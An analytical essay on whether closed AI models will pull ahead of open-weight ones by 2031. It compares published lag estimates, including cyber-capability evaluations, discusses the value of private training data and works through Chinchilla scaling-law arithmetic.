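# Will closed AI models outpace open ones by 2031? Training data and the gap between them

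## What open and closed models are, and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers set during training that encode what the model has learned about language, facts and reasoning. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and run it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can reach the model only through an app or a paid programming interface.

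The best closed models have led the best open-weight ones since at least May 2024, the start of the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026). Recently the lead has been a few months. It is unclear whether it will be larger in December 2031 than in December 2026. One reason to expect a larger lead is that the companies behind closed models may be able to obtain training data that nobody else can use, especially the internal records of other companies.

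### What a release of weights contains

Published weights come as ordinary files. The largest of six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, has about 375 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and takes up 758 gigabytes. The smallest, meant for phones, takes up 2.2 gigabytes. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is too large to run on a laptop. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

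Whoever holds the files can run the model on their own machines, rent it out to others, or train it further on their own data without sending that data anywhere. For example, the Chinese display maker BOE built a factory model by training domestic open-weight models on data from its production lines, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026). Developers can also gain from publishing weights because other organisations can then host the model on their own hardware, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A release is also hard to undo because copies spread, so the best available open-weight model can hardly get worse, even if it stops improving.

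The terms "open" and "closed" describe individual models rather than companies. The research group Epoch AI classifies each model in its database by how people can access it, and several developers have both open and closed models. Alibaba published the weights of many of its Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only as a service. Google and OpenAI keep their top models closed but have released the weights of smaller ones.

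An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one, although much of the press uses the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. That definition requires the weights, the complete code that trained and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The information must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, but the data itself may stay private if the developer cannot share it. Almost no leading developer meets this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the recipe for its training data.

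Some developers do publish their training data. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of it, along with its code and 380 intermediate versions of its models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did much the same in *Olmo 3* for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Neither family leads the open-weight field. Outsiders mostly cannot see the training data for the leading models, open or closed, so they cannot directly check how much of the closed models' lead comes from better data. They also often cannot rule out that a model was trained on the test questions, a concern that Ettinger and colleagues raise about open-weight models with undisclosed data.

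### How developers train a model, and on what

Developers train models in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The two fully open model families are useful examples because their developers disclose how much training data they used.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts each next token throughout a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The K2-Horizon flagship was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Pretraining requires a large amount of reasonably good text, but no labels or teacher. The text can also be synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote it. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data for its pretraining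 collection.

Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, higher-quality selection of data. The K2-Horizon flagship trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage, made up of long documents, worked reasoning, code and logs of software agents carrying out tasks. Olmo 3 had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 100 billion of mid-training, plus a short stage on long documents.

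After that, the kind of data changes. In training on examples, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. Each demonstration is either a request with a good answer or the full log of a task done well, and a person or a stronger model has to produce it. Ettinger and colleagues then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other.

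Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a reliable way to tell success from failure, but no demonstrations. The model attempts a task in a training environment, such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a simulated customer. A checking program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever the successful attempts had in common. In Olmo 3, this stage comes last. The K2 Team reversed the order for its flagship. It first used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, including one for search and one for knowledge work, then merged their weights into a single model and used demonstrations to fix the remaining weaknesses.

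A company's records could be used at any of these stages. Ten years of email is text for pretraining. A resolved support ticket, with the complaint at the top and the fix at the bottom, is close to being a demonstration. A working copy of the firm's software, with some way to check whether the right invoice went out, is a training environment. One firm's archive would probably be a tiny fraction of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set, but it might be much more valuable as a source of realistic tasks. It therefore matters which use people mean when they discuss the value of enterprise data.

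### Who makes them

The main developers of closed models in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Elon Musk's xAI somewhat behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model in Raschka's 3 December comparison.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, about three months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. Other strong Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which makes the GLM series. First place changes hands quickly. As recently as September, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model in the world, ahead of some closed models from xAI and Google. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December and about six months behind the frontier. Mozilla found that in August 2026,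 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

This makes it hard to separate the comparison between open and closed models from the one between China and the United States. If the best open-weight models fall further behind, the cause may be something that specifically holds back Chinese developers, such as American limits on chip exports, and have little to do with openness.

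### Three meanings of "outpace"

The five years run from December 2026 to December 2031, and the comparison on both dates is between publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release, but those models do not count here.

On one reading, closed models outpace open ones if the lag grows, where the lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The increase came only from 29 days passing without a better open-weight release. So if the leading open developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a day every day, however good their unpublished models were.

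On another reading, closed models outpace open ones if the score gap grows, meaning the difference in test score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a single date. The score gap and the time lag can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on that scale it puts the average gap for 2026 at four months and 8 points, which implies that the frontier was rising by roughly 2 points a month. If the frontier sped up to 4 points a month while open developers cut their lag to three months, the score gap would grow to 12 points. Both sides of the argument could then claim to be right, because open models would be closer in time but further behind in capability.

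The remaining reading is the hardest to measure: closed models might become more useful in real work without the usual tests showing it. Amazon (2026) published figures that bear on this when it launched Ergo. Alongside public tests it used tasks from its own businesses, whose data it had kept out of training. These are the best scores, out of 100, on five of the tests:

| Test | Best closed | Best open-weight |
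|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, software) | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, software) | 65.2 | 63.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, software) | 69.9 | 31.5 |
| Amazon's software engineering tasks (private) | 85.3 | 65.4 |
| Amazon's very long tasks (private) | 72.6 | 20.5 |

Open models appear to have caught up with closed ones on DeepSWE, but they are far behind on Amazon's very long tasks. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and has invested in Anthropic, which made the top-scoring closed model in every row. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also finished far ahead of every open-weight model on the private tasks. Keeping the test questions secret cannot fully explain the gap, because FrontierSWE is public and shows a wide gap too. Long, difficult tasks seem to separate open and closed models at least as well as unseen tasks do.

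The last row also shows that a large score gap can go with a short lag. Ergo trails by 52 points there, but it scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5.5, a leading closed model from April 2026 (7.3). So closed models probably passed Ergo's level at most about seven months before its release. The score gap matters to a buyer who needs very long tasks done this month, while the lag matters to someone asking how soon a given capability will be free to download.

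The essay *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

### The argument from data

The case that data will carry closed models further ahead has four steps:

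1. A model's capability grows with the data that goes into its training.
2. Public text is limited.
3. Closed developers can get private data that others cannot.
4. Therefore closed models pull ahead.

Others have already made similar arguments. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" and expects them to stay close only in coding, partly because so much code is public on the website GitHub. This implies that open models will fall behind wherever good data is private. Amazon's software results fit poorly with the expectation about coding, since closed models lead by about 38 points on one of the four software tests in the table and by about 20 on another. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), attributes the Western closed models' lead in long and complicated work partly to data gathered from people using their products. If that is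 right, step three is already happening without anyone having to buy an archive, but the commentary includes no measurement of how much this data is worth.

Step one has to hold for the data in question and at today's scale. The improvement in models as they went from one trillion tokens of web text to ten trillion is weak evidence for this if the data now available is a few billion tokens of text from other people's meetings. Step two would not widen the gap by itself, because a shortage of public text affects both open and closed developers. It could even narrow the gap if the leading developers ran short first.

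Step three contains two claims, that closed developers can get private data and that open developers cannot, and the second looks weaker. Amazon can draw tasks from its retail, logistics and chip-design operations, and it publishes weights. The Open Source Initiative's definition explicitly allows training data that the developer cannot share, so a model trained on private data can still qualify as fully open source. The reluctance of the companies that own the records may well hold open developers back. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a firm might license its email to a developer that keeps its weights private but refuse one that will publish them for anyone to probe. Western firms may have further reasons to refuse a Chinese buyer.

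Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the gain from private data stays private and is large compared with everything else that advances the frontier, such as computing power and better methods. The gain is far from certain to stay private, because open developers can train on a closed model's outputs (a technique called distillation) and so pick up some of what it learned without seeing the records. The conclusion may also be true for one meaning of "outpace" and false for another. A model trained on the ticket queues of a thousand companies would probably improve at handling tickets well before it improved at anything in the standard tests, so customers could notice the difference while the measured lag stayed at three or four months.

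## How far open models trail closed ones

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from how the lag is measured, especially whether a near tie counts as catching up and whether the lag keeps growing between releases. The rest comes mostly from the choice of tests, and the longest estimates tend to come from tests that developers could not practise on.

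### Epoch AI's method

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to work out a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. Look back through the models that held the overall record, and find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
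3. Count the days since that date.

The published lag is the average of these daily counts.

Step 2 needs a significance test because every ECI score is an estimate. Epoch AI drew random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index on each sample. In each refit, it compared the open-weight model with each past record holder. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. This rule favours open models, since one that is probably a little worse than its rival still counts as having caught up.

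Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule can matter. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. GPT-5 held the record at 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. But if the refits put it level with Gemini 3 Pro, the frontier passed it no earlier than 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the lag was at most a little over four months.

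Over the whole period, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. The average would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be strictly higher. Four months is close to the shortest lag the data allow, so six months is the better guess at the actual lag.

Epoch AI measured the score gap as the difference between the best score overall and the best open-weight score on each day. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has since been smaller at times. On 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla put it at 5 points.

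An earlier Epoch AI study, from October 2025, estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3), with a score gap of 7 points (0 to 14). The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because four months is well within the earlier interval and the older study averaged over score levels while the newer one averaged over days.

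The gap also varied widely around its three-year average. DeepSeek-V2 did not match GPT-4 until about 14 months after GPT-4 came out, but the gap closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. The gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

### Converting months into points

Let F(t) be the frontier's score at date t, and let L be the lag. The best open-weight model today scores what the frontier scored L months ago, which is F(t − L). The score gap G is therefore

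G = F(t) − F(t − L) = v × L

where v is the frontier's average speed over those L months. This holds by definition, provided that both quantities use the same scale and that catching up means reaching the same score.

Since April 2024 the ECI frontier has risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. At that rate, a six-month lag equals 7.5 points, close to the 8-point gap that Epoch AI measured, while a four-month lag equals only 5. The 8-point gap should be compared with the six-month lag, because the four-month figure counts ties as catching up and the 8-point figure does not. Dividing 8 points by four months would overstate the frontier's rise, giving 2 points a month.

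If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same six-month lag would equal a 15-point gap. Open developers would have to halve their lag to keep the score gap unchanged. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Moonshot's July model was about six months behind, and at least four. The post adds: "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

Faster progress at the frontier also lengthens the lag, but only after a delay. The lag measures how long ago closed models had the scores that open models have now, so it stays constant as long as open models improve as fast as closed models did at those scores. Suppose the lag is six months and the frontier doubles its speed today, to 30 points a year, while open models continue at 15. For the next six months, the lag stays the same while the score gap grows from 7.5 points to 15. Open models then reach the scores where closed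 models sped up, and the lag starts to grow by half a month every month. So if closed models start to pull away between now and 2031, the score gap should widen before the lag does.

For the same reason, none of these lags forecasts how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier, which nobody can measure until they get there. Each lag is the time since closed models were at the level open models have reached today.

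### Results on other scales

Raschka used the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched or beaten its score. On the day their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64, with no steady trend across the four. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind.

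On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 31 points, and its lag had reached 93 days. Ergo trailed by 45 points, with a lag of 177 days. These points are on a different scale from ECI points and cannot be compared with them directly.

Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months are closer than they sound. If open developers published a new best model every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 64 days to 164 before each new release. Its daily average would be 114 days, or nearly four months. The lag at release is the right figure for judging how good a new model is, while the daily average shows how far behind the best downloadable model usually is.

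The lag on release day can also be short while the score gap is wide. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) applied nearly the same rule to the Intelligence Index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. A trend line in Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) showed the lag on that index reaching zero on the same day for which Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

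Mozilla measured capability by task length instead of test scores, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's fit to these data puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose horizons double every 5.5 months. With regular doubling, that lag means that at any given moment the best closed model handles tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the best open one does. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a horizon of about 7 hours for its open counterpart.

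In the same fit, open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the fit isn't reliable enough to extrapolate that far. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and by spring 2026 METR had tested few recent open models. One that it did test, a November 2025 version of Kimi K2, had a horizon of about an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier.

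The lag is also longer in visual reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test that uses 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Models' scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If scores rose evenly, a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points.

### Cyber security

Governments follow the lag on hacking skills closely because it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a comparable tool. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked these skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The other is a set of cyber ranges, simulated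 networks that the model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The range result also doesn't show whether a model that stalls halfway through an attack lacked the hacking skill to continue or lost track of a long plan.

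UK AISI gave every model the same token limit. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so a comparison at equal cost would be more favorable to the open model.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. Right after such a jump, the time lag can look short even though the gap in scores is very wide. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber at its release but was significantly below the strongest closed American models.

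Kimi K3 did better a month later but was still far behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On a test built from 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41.

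Open models have since closed at least some of that gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they had little commercial reason to praise the model's abilities. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber tests matched what closed models had scored 6 to 7 months earlier. UK AISI's July figure came from different tests, so the comparison does not show that the lag has grown since then.

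### Public and private tests

Two sets of tests give very different lags for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek chose and reported, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine tests of its own choosing and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational measurement called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

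p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best account for the observed successes and failures. CAISI then restated the abilities on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. On a given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 12 times as high.

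That score gap comes from a few of the tests. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics (97% against 100% on one test) and on graduate-level science questions (90% against 96%). It was far behind on two tests that CAISI describes as held out, meaning that the tasks are not public: PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language (44% against 78%), and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79%). Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation, because V4 Pro was just as far behind on hacking challenges from a university's training platform (32% against 71%), which CAISI does not list as held out. Also, the gap cannot be wide on tests where both models score 90% or more, whatever the difference in ability.

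CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare, but it committed to its tests in advance rather than picking them by result. It also ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the model's poor results.

These are the main estimates of the lag:

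| Source | Date or period | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 without ties |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
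| Barry | October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days (64 at release) |

The broadest evidence on public and private tests comes from the essay that found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the lag between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. By spring 2026 the lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both, it had been shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

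The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. The study has only about 110 crossings, or six to seven per test, spread over more than three years, so few fall in any one period and a single odd result can move the curve. One crossing, with a gap of about ten months, comes from Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test that many open models never took. The writers tried to drop crossings where an untested model would probably have got there first, but this required judgement, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first pass.

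Most of the other flaws would make the lag on private tests look too long. The tests usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, and the ARC puzzles had passed through closed developers' servers. All three tests that the essay classes as reasoning are private, so open models may lag on them because they are worse at that kind of puzzle, not because the tests are private.

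So 8 to 10 months is probably too high as a general estimate of the gap, though the difference between public and private tests still seems real. CAISI's estimate of 8 months avoids the worst of these problems. The tests DeepSeek selected itself gave a gap of 2 months.

### Why the two kinds of test differ

Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models harder to public benchmarks. A developer can do this without training on the answers, by building practice tasks that resemble a well-known test, trying many variations of its training and keeping whichever raises the score. The model improves, but more on the test than on similar work. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese developers can keep up wherever someone can build a training environment that mirrors a test in the Artificial Analysis index. He presumes that they care slightly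 more about benchmarks than the closed American developers do, since they want to be seen as close behind the leaders. But he calls it naive to attribute their position to overfitting, and describes the models as strong.

Closed developers tune their models to benchmarks too. Lambert cites Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent scores but hardly featured in the agent tools people were using. Tuning distorts the comparison between open and closed models only to the extent that one side does more of it, and nobody outside the companies has measured that difference directly.

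Epoch AI also suspects an underestimate because closed developers do not always release their best models, and a comparison of publicly available models leaves those out. Anthropic, for instance, at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders.

Benchmarks also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by one fixed set, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was made. Lambert thinks the field's attention moves on every 12 to 18 months, most recently from chat and mathematics to coding, and now towards work such as accounting, law and healthcare. Open models can look level with closed ones on the last period's benchmarks while closed developers are already working on the next period's tasks.

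Mozilla's comparisons from the summer of 2026 fit that pattern, although vendors ran most of the tests. Kimi K3 nearly tied with OpenAI's best model on work in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 to its 88.8. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. The widest gap was in finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 41%. Professional work and very long documents are also where companies' internal records seem most useful as training data.

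## How much a model improves when it is trained on more data

The argument from data starts from the claim that a model becomes more capable when it is trained on more data. This is broadly true of pretraining, and researchers can estimate the size of the improvement, but each gain takes more text than the last. They can also predict well only the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and loss is a poor guide to what an unfamiliar kind of text, such as company records, would add.

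### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values are constants that the researchers chose to match their training runs.

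E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training reveals which day comes after "the meeting is on". A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to hold the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen too little text, and it shrinks as the data grows. The formula assumes that the model sees every token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out, so it needs amending when developers repeat text.

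Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to split a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they held the model size fixed and varied the amount of text. In another, they fixed the compute at nine levels and gave larger models less text, to find the model size with the lowest loss at each level. Then they fitted the formula to all the results. In all three analyses, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at roughly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about three times the parameters and three times the text.

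This overturned the advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) that most extra compute should go into model size. For ten times the compute, that paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest model of the standard design had 530 billion parameters, yet most large models were still trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to how the earlier paper estimated the results of short training runs. It used measurements taken partway through long runs, when a model performs worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point.

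"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" recommended training smaller models on more text, and tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This was only one comparison at that scale, but Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other task. By the same reasoning, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, so the supply of text became a serious constraint.

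### What doubling the data buys

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the K2-Horizon flagship saw in pretraining, and doubles them. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, B is 410.7 and β is 0.2849, so the data term is

410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.2849 ≈ 0.072

The term in the loss that depends on the amount of training data is 0.059 at 30 trillion tokens. Doubling the data always cuts this term by about 18%, because 2^−0.2849 is about 0.82, and leaves the other two terms unchanged. For a model with a trillion parameters, doubling the data from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens lowers the total loss from 1.800 to 1.787. This means the probability that the model gives to the correct next token typically rises by 1.3% of its previous value.

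The estimated improvement depends on how the formula is fitted to the data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, which a lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed. The 2022 paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which matters when the number being raised to that power is in the trillions.

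| Constants | B | β | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 30 trillion | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

With the refitted constants, doubling the training data removes 22% of the data term, a larger share than with the original constants. But the term starts out less than half as large, so the loss falls only about half as much. The refit is probably more accurate, because it matches the recovered data better and implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70.

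Both fits also extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since the longest of the original runs used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of 15 trillion. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from the standard procedure missing the best fit, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. I would therefore trust only the rough size of the worked example's result, that doubling 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by something like a hundredth.

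The formula implies that more data keeps lowering the loss, but each equal gain takes more data than the last. With the original constants, going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.013, and doubling again to 60 trillion lowers it by 0.011. Halving the data term takes about 11 times as much text with those constants, or about 7 times with the refitted ones.

More data also does little for a model that is too small. For a model with a billion parameters, the size term is 0.36 using the original constants. If that model has already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, unlimited further text would lower its loss by only 0.07, while making it ten times larger would lower it by about 0.2.

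Having more text than a rival therefore gives a developer little advantage by itself. Suppose a closed developer has 30 trillion tokens, an open one has 15 trillion, and their models are otherwise alike. The closed model's loss is then lower by 0.007 to 0.013. If both developers double their data, the difference shrinks, even though the closed developer still has twice as much. Like the score gap, this difference applies to a single date, and the formula doesn't give a lag in months. If company records were no more useful than ordinary text, adding a trillion tokens of them would lower the loss of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens by only about 0.001.

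In the formula, extra data helps a large model as much as a small one. But *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when models were limited to between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens, larger models lost more from having less data. Fresh text may therefore help the largest models more than the formula implies, at least when text is scarce. However, better training methods can substitute for extra data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its best training recipe, given 200 million tokens, could match the loss of a standard recipe given 5.17 times as much data. The paper's fitted curves predict that this saving persists with larger amounts of text.

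### From loss to test scores

Buyers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so researchers also try to predict benchmark scores, usually in two stages. First, they use the training compute to predict either the model's loss or the probability it will assign to the correct answers. Then they convert that number into a score, using an S-shaped curve fitted to results from smaller models.

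Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up over the two stages, and they predict the score directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula also gives an S-shaped curve. If more training cuts −log Q by a fifth, a score of 5% rises to 9%, 50% rises to 57%, and 95% rises only to 96%. The same improvement in training can therefore widen the score gap a lot on one test and hardly at all on another.

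They fitted this formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. So benchmark scores can be predictable, at least for modest increases in compute and with the mix of training data held fixed.

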